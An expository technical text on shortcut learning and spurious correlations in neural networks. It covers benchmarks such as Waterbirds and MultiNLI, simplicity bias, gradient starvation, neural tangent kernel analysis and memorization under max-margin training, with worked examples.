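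The four models had similar scores for different reasons. The Decomposable Attention model has no information about word order, so it can't distinguish the two sentences about the doctors and the lawyer, and can't represent the intended rule. BERT receives word order and performs well on other tasks that require telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues attribute its failure largely to the scarcity of counterexamples in MultiNLI.

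McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give further evidence that BERT can fit MultiNLI in more than one way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. Accuracy on MultiNLI's own held-out data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The copies fit the data about equally well but disagreed widely on the swaps, so the problem is underspecified. At least one copy got about two thirds of the swaps right, so BERT can express much of the intended rule and can learn that much from MultiNLI.

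### Newer models

Many papers in 2026 still train the networks from 2019, and ordinary training still gives similar results. Jo and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 62.6% on Waterbirds, 47.7% on CelebA and 58.6% on CivilComments, where the average accuracy is 92.1%. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims.

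Some newer image models do much better. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. Accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 72.7% with a small version of DINOv2 (21 million weights) and 92.8% with a version that has 1.1 billion weights. The classifiers were trained on the ordinary Waterbirds training set, with its misleading backgrounds and no group labels, so prior training can remove most of the problem.

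It does not always do so. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained all the weights of two vision-language models on a dataset in which 95% of the images had matching backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for CLIP and 70.3% for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind.

Vision-language models can also classify images without training on the benchmark, by comparing each image with short descriptions of the classes. Zaazou and Thomas tested both models this way and found worst-group accuracies of about 51%. Because the models weren't trained on Waterbirds, this result doesn't show which feature they would learn from its training set. In *SpurLens* (2025), every multimodal language model tested was less accurate on some backgrounds than on others, though some of the errors may have occurred because the pasted images look unnatural.

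Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models in the same way. On CelebA, the models trained on the best of 24 datasets had an average worst-group accuracy of 86.2%. They also used UrbanCars, in which a car appears with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, on an urban or a rural background. The object and the background are both spurious features, and combining them with the two classes of car gives eight groups. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

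### Full ties with a measured simplicity

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks prefer simple features. They needed a definition of "simple" that did not depend on what networks learn. They built artificial datasets in which each example is a list of numbers (50 by default) and each number is one feature.

A linear feature is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. A k-slab feature has k regions that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. A feature's simplicity is the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature alone, which is one for a linear feature, four for a 5-slab feature and six for a 7-slab feature.

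One dataset has a linear feature and forty-nine 5-slab features, all of which predict the label perfectly. Another has one 5-slab feature and forty-nine 7-slab features. Shah and colleagues randomly rotated the data before training, so the features did not line up with the network's inputs.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network uses by replacing a feature's values in the test examples with values drawn from other examples regardless of label. This keeps the feature's overall distribution but removes its connection with the label. If a network uses only the linear feature, randomizing that feature lowers accuracy to 50%, and randomizing the other 49 changes nothing. A network might give some weight to a redundant feature without needing it to predict the label, so the researchers also compared the scores behind the predictions, which would shift if the other features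 contributed.

On both datasets, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks relied only on the simplest feature. Randomizing all the complex features left even the networks' scores essentially unchanged. A wide network still relied only on the linear feature when the data also contained 249 complex ones. In the second dataset the simplest feature was a 5-slab, so the preference for simple features is not limited to linear ones.

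When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature, which was linear, and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones. The networks could therefore represent and learn the complex features, and there was no reason to ignore them in either the training data or held-out data. This is strong evidence that the learner's inductive bias caused the reliance on the linear feature. That reliance also makes the network less robust, because a small change to the linear feature is enough to reverse its prediction, while a classifier that used all the features would have a larger margin.

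Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler case, in which one feature is linear, one is a 3-slab and the other d − 2 are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units, and gradient descent trains only the weights into that layer. After a constant number of steps, with high probability, the test error is close to zero and the weights have sizes of roughly

linear feature: 2/√k
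3-slab feature: at most of order 1/(√(dk) · log d)

The ratio between the two grows at least as fast as √d, up to logarithmic factors, and the weights on the slab feature barely move from their random starting values. The theorem covers large d, a particular starting scale for the weights and a short period of training, so it does not by itself explain the experiments with deeper networks.

### Digits above photographs

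MNIST-CIFAR applies the same idea to images. Each image has a handwritten digit on top and a small CIFAR-10 photograph below. Images in one class show a 0 above a car, and images in the other show a 1 above a truck. Later papers call such images Dominoes. Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, and all of them relied only on the digit. Randomizing the photographs had no visible effect on their scores.

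The digit and the photograph are slightly less equal as predictors than the features in the artificial datasets. GoogLeNet, another network of the same set, reached 95.4% accuracy on new images when it was trained on the photographs alone, while the digits allow 100%, so a network that uses the digit has a small advantage on held-out data. The claim that the digit is simpler is based on how easily networks learn it, because no one can count the linear pieces in the boundary between cars and trucks.

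### When the simple feature is worse

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it could predict the label with at most 95% accuracy. The other features were 7-slabs and still predicted the label perfectly. The researchers trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers and chose the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay that gave the best validation accuracy. The networks still relied only on the linear feature and scored 94 to 95% on test data. Without the linear feature, they learned the 7-slabs and scored 100%.

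The selected functions were about five points less accurate on held-out data than a function that the same networks could learn, so the inductive bias outweighed evidence in the data rather than just breaking a tie. Under a smaller tolerance, the selected functions would not count as data-consistent. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks fitted most of the examples that the linear feature gets wrong. They did so without using the slabs and gained nothing on new data, so they must have memorized many of these examples. The ResNet-50 on Waterbirds showed a similar pattern, with 100% accuracy on the waterbirds on land in its training set and 60% on new ones.

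Other networks respond much more to a few exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet on three kinds of Dominoes images, which pair a digit in the top half with a photograph, a picture of clothing or a second digit in the bottom half. When the top digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, although in some of these cases the bottom half could still be decoded from networks whose output ignored it. When the top digit matched in 99% or 95% of the training images, the networks also learned to use the bottom half. One possible reason the results differ from Shah and colleagues' is that an exception in Dominoes shows a clear digit of the wrong class, whereas the noisy linear values in their experiment all lie close to zero, where the feature is weak evidence for either class.

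Removing the minority examples from the Waterbirds training set, so that bird and background predict the label equally well, also lowers worst-group accuracy. It fell from 73.8% to 38.4% for Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50, and in Zaazou and Thomas's experiments it fell from 72.6% to 23.8% for CLIP and from 70.3% to 19.4% for SigLIP 2. A network that used only the background would score about 0% on the minority groups, so all three still made some use of the bird. They had been pretrained on many other images, and training on the new data does not erase what they had learned.

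A full tie is the better test of inductive bias because the data favor neither feature, so a consistent preference must come from the learner. This holds only if the network can learn each feature separately and starts without relevant training. To measure how easily counterexamples would change the choice, researchers need a near tie, in which they can vary the number of exceptions. But the result then depends not only on the learner's bias but also on how much information the spurious feature adds and on the network's capacity to memorize the exceptions.

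### Limits of planted features

Waterbirds has only four types of scene, and its birds are visibly pasted onto them. Shah and colleagues use features that are separate numbers, while the bird and the water in a real photograph share edges, light and colour. They suggest that spurious features in real data tend to be simple, but they assumed this in designing their experiments and didn't test it.

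Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups someone has listed. Rammohan and colleagues found that the birds in Waterbirds tend to be in the centre of the image. One method that trains a network to find the relevant parts of an image scored 96.1% on the worst group, but 18.2 points less when they tested it on off-centre birds. A classifier can therefore seem to have stopped relying on the background while it depends on the bird's position. The choice of groups also affects the score. Jo and colleagues divide CivilComments into 16 groups, while Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, use four because they record only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

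Another difficulty is that "ordinary training" covers many recipes. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds was 6.7% after one pass through the data, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 60.0% after 300 passes with the standard penalty. Average accuracy was between 93% and 98% in all three cases. Izmailov and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% without tuning for the worst group.

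Most researchers choose training settings and decide when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does. This requires group labels. The Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful because its backgrounds are balanced, which gives it 599 images in which the bird and background don't match, compared with 240 in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues built it this way to compare methods under stable settings, and they warn that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data. In a copy of Waterbirds with a validation set skewed like that, only 13 validation images show a waterbird on land, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by almost 8 points.

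Tuning on a balanced set also adds information that the training data lack, namely that people want the bird rule. A good score after this tuning shows that the network can learn a rule that works on all the groups. It is weaker evidence about which rule the network would have learned from the training data alone, because the researchers partly selected the rule themselves.

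## How gradient descent learns the easier feature first

Shah and colleagues' networks did not use some features that predicted the label perfectly, although the same networks learned those features when nothing simpler was available. A model with two inputs and two weights shows how training can produce this preference for simpler features, and it can be worked through by hand.

### The first step

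Suppose a photograph consists of two numbers, x = (b_c·y, b_s·a). The label y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a is +1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land. The first number represents the bird and the second the background, and the positive constants b_c and b_s set the size of each signal. The background matches the label with probability α. The classifier is linear, f(x) = w_c·b_c·y + w_s·b_s·a, and both weights start at zero.

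The margin of an example is m = y·f(x), and its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The slope of this loss is −σ(−m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start every margin is zero, so every slope is −1/2, and one gradient step with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δw_c = (η/2) E[y · b_c y] = (η/2) b_c
Δw_s = (η/2) E[y · b_s a] = (η/2) b_s (2α − 1)

The factor 2α − 1 is the mean of y·a, which is +1 with probability α and −1 otherwise. The spurious weight therefore grows faster when b_s(2α − 1) exceeds b_c. With b_c = 1, b_s = 3 and α = 0.95, b_s(2α − 1) is 2.7, so the weight on the background grows faster. With α = 0.55 it is only 0.3, so the weight on the bird grows faster.

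The feature with the larger weight does not always determine the prediction, because each weight multiplies a signal of a different size. After one step, the bird adds (η/2)b_c² to the margin, while the background adds (η/2)b_s²(2α − 1) on majority examples and subtracts it on minority examples. The classifier therefore gets every minority example wrong if b_s²(2α − 1) exceeds b_c². At α = 0.95 these values are 8.1 and 1, so it gets them all wrong. At α = 0.55 they are 0.9 and 1, so it gets them right by a small margin. At α = 0.6 the bird has the larger weight (1 against 0.6), but the background has the larger effect on the margin (1.8 against 1), so the classifier still gets the minority examples wrong.

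Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for very wide networks. Their condition is β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the two features. They don't define "strength", but in the linear model b_s² and b_c² play that role. When the condition holds, the expected margin is positive for majority examples and negative for minority ones for an initial period. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its scores for landbirds on land. Its scores for the background alone settled much sooner than its scores for the bird alone.

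### Gradient starvation

The background's head start matters because it slows the learning of the bird feature. The gradient from each example contains the factor σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the background has given the majority examples a large margin, those examples hardly change any weight, including the weight on the bird. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues analysed it in 2021. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) summarizes that work as describing cases in which minimizing the usual classification loss captures only some of the predictive features.

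We can calculate how strong the effect is in the two-number model. Let u = w_c·b_c be the bird's contribution to the margin and v = w_s·b_s the background's. Majority examples have margin u + v and minority examples u − v. If the steps are small, then

du/dt = b_c² [ α σ(−u−v) + (1−α) σ(−u+v) ]
dv/dt = b_s² [ α σ(−u−v) − (1−α) σ(−u+v) ]

Every example pushes u up, but the minority examples push v down. While u is still small, v stops growing at log(α/(1−α)), or 2.9 for α = 0.95, because the two groups' pushes on v cancel there. By then the bracket in the first equation has fallen from 1/2 to 2α(1−α), so the bird feature grows at 4α(1−α) times its original speed. That factor is 99% for α = 0.55, 19% for α = 0.95 and 4% for α = 0.99.

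The bird feature keeps growing because the minority examples, which the classifier gets wrong, still have large gradients. For α = 0.95, it overtakes the background when both contributions are about 1.8, and from then on the classifier gets the minority examples right. The bird feature takes about three times as long to reach that level as it would if the background carried no information. The background's contribution levels off at about 1.5, half its earlier value.

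In a full tie, with α = 1, no examples push v down, and the two contributions stay in the ratio b_c² to b_s², here 1 to 9. The training loss goes to zero while the classifier remains wrong about every duck on a lawn. A linear classifier can express the bird rule by setting w_s to zero, and that rule fits the training data equally well. The outcome depends on the sizes of the two signals and on starting training from zero.

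### Predictivity and availability

The condition for the first step depends on both how well a feature predicts the label and how large it is in the input. Hermann and colleagues treat these as separate properties. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They vary availability by multiplying a feature by a constant, which they call amplification, or by passing it through random nonlinear layers that the model has to undo.

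In their main experiments, each example has a core feature and a shortcut feature, both drawn from bell curves that overlap between the classes. Each feature lies along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and the core feature has a predictivity of 90%. After training the model on 3,200 examples, they test it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and measure how closely its answers follow each one. They then subtract a statistically optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the model's, because the optimal classifier also uses both features when neither is perfect. The difference, called the shortcut bias, lies between −1 and 1.

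When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was the worse predictor. The bias reached 0.53 in one case and was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

The result for linear models differs from the two-number model, where a linear classifier favoured the larger feature, because Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap. No linear classifier gets every example right, so the loss has a single best solution. If we make a feature three times larger, its best weight becomes three times smaller and the predictions stay the same. Amplification therefore changes how quickly a linear classifier approaches the solution, but not the predictions it makes once it gets there. A nonlinear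 network can represent many more functions, and amplification affects which one it learns.

The same thing happens with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image and used their colours as the two features. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger than the square, even when that colour was the worse predictor. In photographs of birds, the background usually covers more pixels than the bird, which may be one reason networks use it so readily. In a version of Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 99%, a ResNet-18 depended on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on the minority groups. These changes did not affect the background's predictivity, so the improvement is good evidence that availability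 matters in photographs too.

### The neural tangent kernel

For very wide networks, mathematicians can solve the equations of training. If the starting weights have a suitable scale, each weight moves so little that the output stays nearly linear in the weights throughout training. A fixed function, the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), then describes how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output for x. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output over the data that training adjusts independently. Under squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, κ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is the training time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network therefore learns it ten times as fast.

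For the two-number model, the kernel is K(x, x′) = b_c²·y·y′ + b_s²·a·a′. With b_c = 1, b_s = 3 and α = 0.95, its eigenvalues are 9.83 and 0.17. The larger eigenvalue belongs to the pattern a + 0.1y, which is almost pure background. The smaller belongs to y − 0.92a, which is close to zero on majority examples and large on minority examples, so it acts as a correction for the minority groups. The classifier therefore learns the background pattern about 56 times as fast as the correction. With α = 0.55, the ratio of the eigenvalues is only 9.

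In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) extend this idea to linear networks trained on clustered data. They prove that the eigenvalue of a direction grows with the share of examples in the clusters that lie along it, and with the squared distance of those clusters from the origin. Directions that only separate neighbouring clusters have small eigenvalues, so gradient descent learns them slowly. In Waterbirds, the images cluster by background, so the network is slow to learn to tell a duck on a lawn from a landbird on a lawn.

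Lim and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in nonlinear networks. In a small convolutional network, the components with the largest eigenvalues responded to the background in Waterbirds, and in CelebA they responded more to the edges of the face or the background than to the hair. For a pretrained ResNet-18, the researchers measured how well a set of labels lines up with the top eigenfunctions, which they also call availability. The shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on both datasets. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, so the test is not fully independent. In a better-controlled experiment, the shortcut was a patch in the corner of handwritten digits, and the availability of the shortcut labels rose as the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels across.

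Lim and colleagues also find that a linear network can still favour the shortcut after training has finished. For clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions, the final weight on cluster k under squared-error loss is

w_k = π_k r_k / (s² + π_k r_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, r_k the distance of its centre from the origin, and s² the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters at distance 1 with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. If s² = 0.01, their weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the imbalance in the data barely matters. If s² = 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, and the larger cluster dominates.

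Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no availability bias assumes a small variance, which Lim and colleagues criticize as unrealistic. The two results are compatible, because the formula for w_k describes the best linear function for these data under squared error, however training reaches it. When the clusters are noisy, the loss itself favours the larger ones, so training is not choosing between equally good solutions. The shortcut bias measure excludes such cases by subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance. Because the preference comes from the loss, a strong penalty on large outputs does not remove it in Lim and colleagues' analysis. The penalty counteracts gradient starvation but does not change which clusters the squared-error loss favours.

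Hermann and colleagues prove that a preference exists in a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation (the distance of the class averages from zero). When two features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one. When their predictivities are 90% and 85%, by this formula the network favors the worse predictor once it is amplified by more than about 1.24. This figure is no guide to real networks, because the proof replaces the true kernel with an approximation and the difference in sensitivity, which first appears in the ninth derivative, may be tiny. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but little idea of its size. The experiments with these two predictivities used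 an amplification of 64.

### When the core feature is nonlinear

A more basic limit of the kernel account is that the kernel stays fixed, so the hidden units never learn to respond to anything new. In practical networks the hidden units do change during training, and two theorems cover this case.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about where training ends. The input's coordinates are independent once the label is known. One coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold. No other coordinate does, but at least one separates them perfectly with a nonlinear boundary. If an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges under certain technical conditions, it depends only on the coordinate that needs a single threshold, however many others separate the classes nonlinearly. The proof uses a known result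 that such training ends at a maximum-margin solution, which keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary.

This theorem is much more general than Shah and colleagues', which covered one linear and one 3-slab feature. However, its assumptions also make the linear feature larger than the nonlinear ones. The linear coordinate leaves a gap of at least 2 between the classes. In each nonlinear coordinate, the negative class includes 0 and the positive class includes −1 and +1, so no gap is wider than 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where the simple feature is also small.

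LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow training from start to finish. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ. The third value, x₃, matches the label except in a minority share λ of the examples (1 − α in the earlier notation). All the other values are noise. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label, but x₃ does.

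The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers, using a fresh batch of examples at every step. Training goes through three phases.

The first phase is very short, about √(log d / d)/η steps. A unit helps only if its output weight has the same sign as the value of x₃ it responds to. Some units start out mismatched, and in this phase their weight on x₃ changes sign.

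In the next phase, which lasts about (log log d)/η steps, the spurious weights grow exponentially. If w is the size of a unit's weight on x₃ and θ is the size of its starting weights, each step adds an amount proportional to η(w + θ) to w. The XOR weights can grow by a similar proportion per step, but their θ term is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. A unit gets a useful gradient for XOR only when the noise leaves it so close to its threshold that x₁ and x₂ can switch it on or off. By the end of this phase, the network predicts x₃ on nearly every input. Majority examples have a positive margin proportional to w², and minority examples have a negative margin of about the same size.

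Gradient starvation begins in the last phase, which takes up most of training. The XOR feature was already behind, and the spurious feature now starts to slow its growth. If M is the typical size of the margins, the spurious weight changes by about ηw(1 − λ − σ(M)) per step, so its growth slows as M increases. The growth of the XOR weights shrinks by a factor exponential in M.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about log(d)/η steps, with high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where C is a large constant. As d grows, the network misclassifies almost every minority example while classifying almost every majority example correctly. With very small starting weights, this number of steps matches the one in Margalit Glasgow's earlier proof that the same kind of network learns XOR when x₃ carries no information.

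The theorem requires λ, the minority share, to shrink faster than 1/log d. By the end of training, M has reached about log log d, so the gradient from a majority example has fallen to about e^(−M) = 1/log d. If λ were larger than this, the minority examples would push the spurious weights back down and the proof would fail. The condition only describes how λ changes as d grows, so it gives no cut-off for a dataset of a particular size.

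Four hidden units are enough to express the XOR rule:

f(x) = ½ ( |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂| )

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units. The theorem's networks have more than (log d)⁵ units, so they can easily express this function, and Glasgow's proof shows that training can find it when x₃ is uninformative. The XOR rule also has a lower risk than the shortcut, which is wrong on a fraction λ of the examples. Misspecification therefore can't explain the failure. The network fails to learn a function that it can express, and can learn in other circumstances, because it learns an easier feature first. However, the theorem only covers a particular number of steps, so the network might still learn XOR with more training.

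### How long the delay lasts

If λ stays constant as d grows, the minority examples eventually stop the growth of the spurious weights, and XOR has a chance to catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case. They analyse a simplified model with a single hidden unit that carries both features. The spurious weight starts at its balance point, √γ, and the XOR weight starts at a small value w₀. Measuring time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, they find that the XOR weight overtakes the spurious one at

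τ = log(√γ / w₀) / R, with γ = log((1−λ)/λ) and R = 2λ(1−λ)γ

Both parts of R come from the two-number model, where γ was the level at which the background's contribution stopped growing and 2λ(1−λ) was what remained of the gradient for the bird. R has an extra factor of γ because the unit's output weight has grown along with its spurious weight, and a larger output weight speeds up everything the unit learns.

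With w₀ = 0.01, the crossing comes at a time of about 12.6 for λ = 0.1 and 59 for λ = 0.01. At the learning rate of 0.05 that LaBonte and Muthukumar use in their simulations, these times correspond to about 250 and 1,200 steps. Cutting the minority share tenfold therefore makes the delay almost five times as long. For λ = 0.1, starting the XOR weight at 0.1 instead of 0.01 shortens the time from 12.6 to 6.8. The starting weight has a modest effect because it appears inside a logarithm, while the minority share affects the rate.

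The calculation leaves out the time the spurious weight needs to reach its balance point and the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins. It also models the network as a single unit, which is questionable. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, several units learned the XOR feature at around step 500 when λ was large enough. But the units specialized, so that those with large XOR weights had small spurious weights and vice versa. The units with large spurious weights remained after the network had learned XOR.

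### Experiments with harder features

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already found much of this by experiment in *Complexity Matters*, using features whose difficulty they could adjust. Most of their core and spurious features are parities. For ±1 inputs, a parity is the product of the inputs, and it becomes harder to learn as the number of inputs grows. In one standard setting, the spurious feature is a parity of 4 inputs, the core feature is a parity of 10 others, and the two agree on 90% of examples. The network has 100 hidden units and trains on fresh examples throughout.

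In their formula for the first gradient step, the gradient on the spurious feature's inputs contains the factor 2α − 1, as in the two-number model, but it depends on the feature's complexity instead of its size. The gradient for a parity of k inputs is of order n^(−(k−2)/2), where n is the length of the whole input. If the spurious feature is a parity of 4 inputs and the other feature is a parity of 10, the spurious gradient is larger by a factor of about n³, ignoring constants. All the inputs have the same size, so this advantage comes entirely from the spurious feature's simplicity.

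Qiu and colleagues also prove that once part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, the gradient for the core feature falls to 4α(1−α) times what it would be without the correlation. This is the same factor we derived for the two-number model. The factor does not depend on how simple the spurious feature is, but the slowdown starts earlier when that feature is simpler.

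In their experiments, stronger correlations and simpler spurious features generally delayed learning of the core feature for longer. The correlation made little difference until the features agreed on about 80% of the examples, and beyond that the delay rose sharply. The formula is flat over the same range, since 4α(1−α) is still 0.64 at 80% agreement but only 0.36 at 90%. A spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature still caused a delay, which we would not expect from simplicity alone.

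Even when the features agreed on 99% of the examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. This is consistent with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which covers the case where the share of examples on which the features disagree shrinks towards zero and training stops at a set time. In these experiments, that share was fixed and the supply of new examples was endless, and the preference for the easier feature only delayed learning the core feature.

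Networks do not always learn the easier feature first. Qiu and colleagues used "staircase" functions, which add up products such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, so that learning each product helps with the next. When both features were staircases, the network learned them at the same time. The researchers consider staircases more typical of real data than parities because the loss curves for staircases look more like those for real data.

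For parities and staircases, plots of individual hidden units show separate groups for the core and the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues argue that networks trained on photographs divide in the same way, which would explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on the shortcut, but their evidence for this is weaker. They retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds network once to predict the bird and once to predict the background, and counted the units with large weights. They found 135 for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in both groups. But 1,622 units were active before retraining, and random selections of 135 and 72 of them would also share 6 on average. For CelebA, 12 units were shared, and about 14 would be expected by chance. The small overlap is therefore about what we would expect if the network did not separate the two features.

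All these theorems assume random initial weights, but most experiments on Waterbirds start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Qiu and colleagues report that pretrained networks resisted both simpler spurious features and stronger correlations, while randomly initialized networks failed to learn the birds at all. This may be because a pretrained network already responds to birds, which corresponds to a large w₀ in the formula for τ.

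The theorems also assume fresh examples at every step, and most of the parity experiments use them, so the network can reduce its loss on the minority group only by learning the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues instead trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, the network had learned the core feature poorly by the end of many parity runs.

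## Why the shortcut persists when it misclassifies some training examples

Because the training set is finite, a network can fit the minority examples by memorizing them instead of learning the core feature. To memorize an example, the network relies on details peculiar to that example, such as the exact pattern of reeds behind one duck. Those details don't help it classify new images.

In the original Waterbirds experiments, a ResNet-50 fitted all 240 training exceptions to the background rule but did much worse on new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern on other datasets, with accuracy on the minority groups often perfect in training but consistently poor on new examples. This is puzzling when the core feature fits every example. If the bird always determines the label in Waterbirds, using it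 seems simpler than memorizing the exceptions to the background rule.

Gradient starvation explains why the network starts learning the core feature late, but not why that feature stays weaker than the shortcut, since minority examples keep producing large gradients until the network fits them in some way.

### The smallest weights that fit every example

Logistic loss is never exactly zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can still lower the loss by making the weights larger, and it goes on doing so indefinitely. Only the direction of the weights affects the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution:

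ŵ = the w with the smallest ‖w‖² for which y_i (w·x_i) ≥ 1 on every training example i

Training reaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its closest examples, because each example's gradient shrinks like e^(−margin). Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins still move the weights, so the final direction of the weights is a combination of those examples. The loss has no term for the size of the weights or the margin, so the preference for this boundary comes entirely from the learner.

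The theorem holds for linear classifiers from any starting point. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended it to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses that decrease too slowly as the margin grows.

A maximum-margin classifier is therefore "simple" only in the sense that its weights are small, regardless of how many separate details it uses. A solution that memorizes many images can be the maximum-margin one if memorizing each image adds little to the size of the weights.

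### When memorizing is cheaper

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study a setting in which we can work out these costs. Each input is

x = (B·z, y, δ)

The first entry of the input is the shortcut, Bz, where B sets its size and z = ±1 usually matches the label y = ±1. The second entry is the core feature, which always equals y. The remaining entries, δ, are random noise that carries no information about the label, but they differ from one example to the next, so a classifier can use them to memorize the training examples.

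Let a be the weight on the core feature and b the shortcut's contribution to the margin. The shortcut needs a weight of only b/B to contribute b. Majority examples have a margin of a + b, and minority examples have a margin of a − b plus the noise's contribution. Using the core feature alone requires a = 1, so the squared norm of the weights is 1.

Now take B = 10, n = 10 minority examples, and noise of squared length d = 200, and suppose that only the minority examples use the noise. The majority constraint gives b = 1 − a. Each minority example then needs another 2(1 − a) from the noise to reach a margin of 1. In high dimensions the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can add a multiple of each one to its weights without much effect on the other examples. The squared cost is 4(1 − a)²/d per example. The total to minimize is

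a² + K(1 − a)², with K = 1/B² + 4n/d = 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21

The minimum is at a = K/(1 + K) ≈ 0.17, which makes b ≈ 0.83. The squared size of the weights is also about 0.17, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. The memorized noise doesn't help on a new minority example, so the average margin there is a − b ≈ −0.65. The classifier gets about 96% of new minority examples wrong and nearly all new majority examples right.

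Almost all of K comes from memorization, so enlarging the shortcut further would hardly change the result. Adding minority examples would raise K, because the classifier has to memorize each one. Once K exceeds 1, at about 50 minority examples, the core feature contributes more than the shortcut. The number of majority examples does not appear in the formula.

The calculation is approximate because the noise vectors are not exactly perpendicular. Weights that memorize the minority examples also shift the majority margins at random, pushing some below 1. The exact solution includes a correction for this, which grows with the number of majority examples.

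Puli and colleagues prove a theorem that takes these effects into account. Let N be the number of training examples and d the length of the input. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, for large enough N, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature with probability at least 1 − 1/(3N) if

n < N/10, d ≥ C₁ n log(3N) and B > C₂ √(d/n)

The second condition makes memorization easy, and the third makes the shortcut easy to use by comparison. The classifier then gets at most half of new minority examples right. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

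The model can express the core rule, which fits the data perfectly, so it is not misspecified. But the memorizing classifier is as accurate as the core rule only on the training set. If a tenth of the data are minority examples, the memorizing classifier gets nearly a tenth of held-out examples wrong, while the core rule gets none wrong. The memorizing classifier is therefore not data-consistent, and held-out accuracy can distinguish it from the core rule, which would be impossible if the two were equally accurate on held-out data as well.

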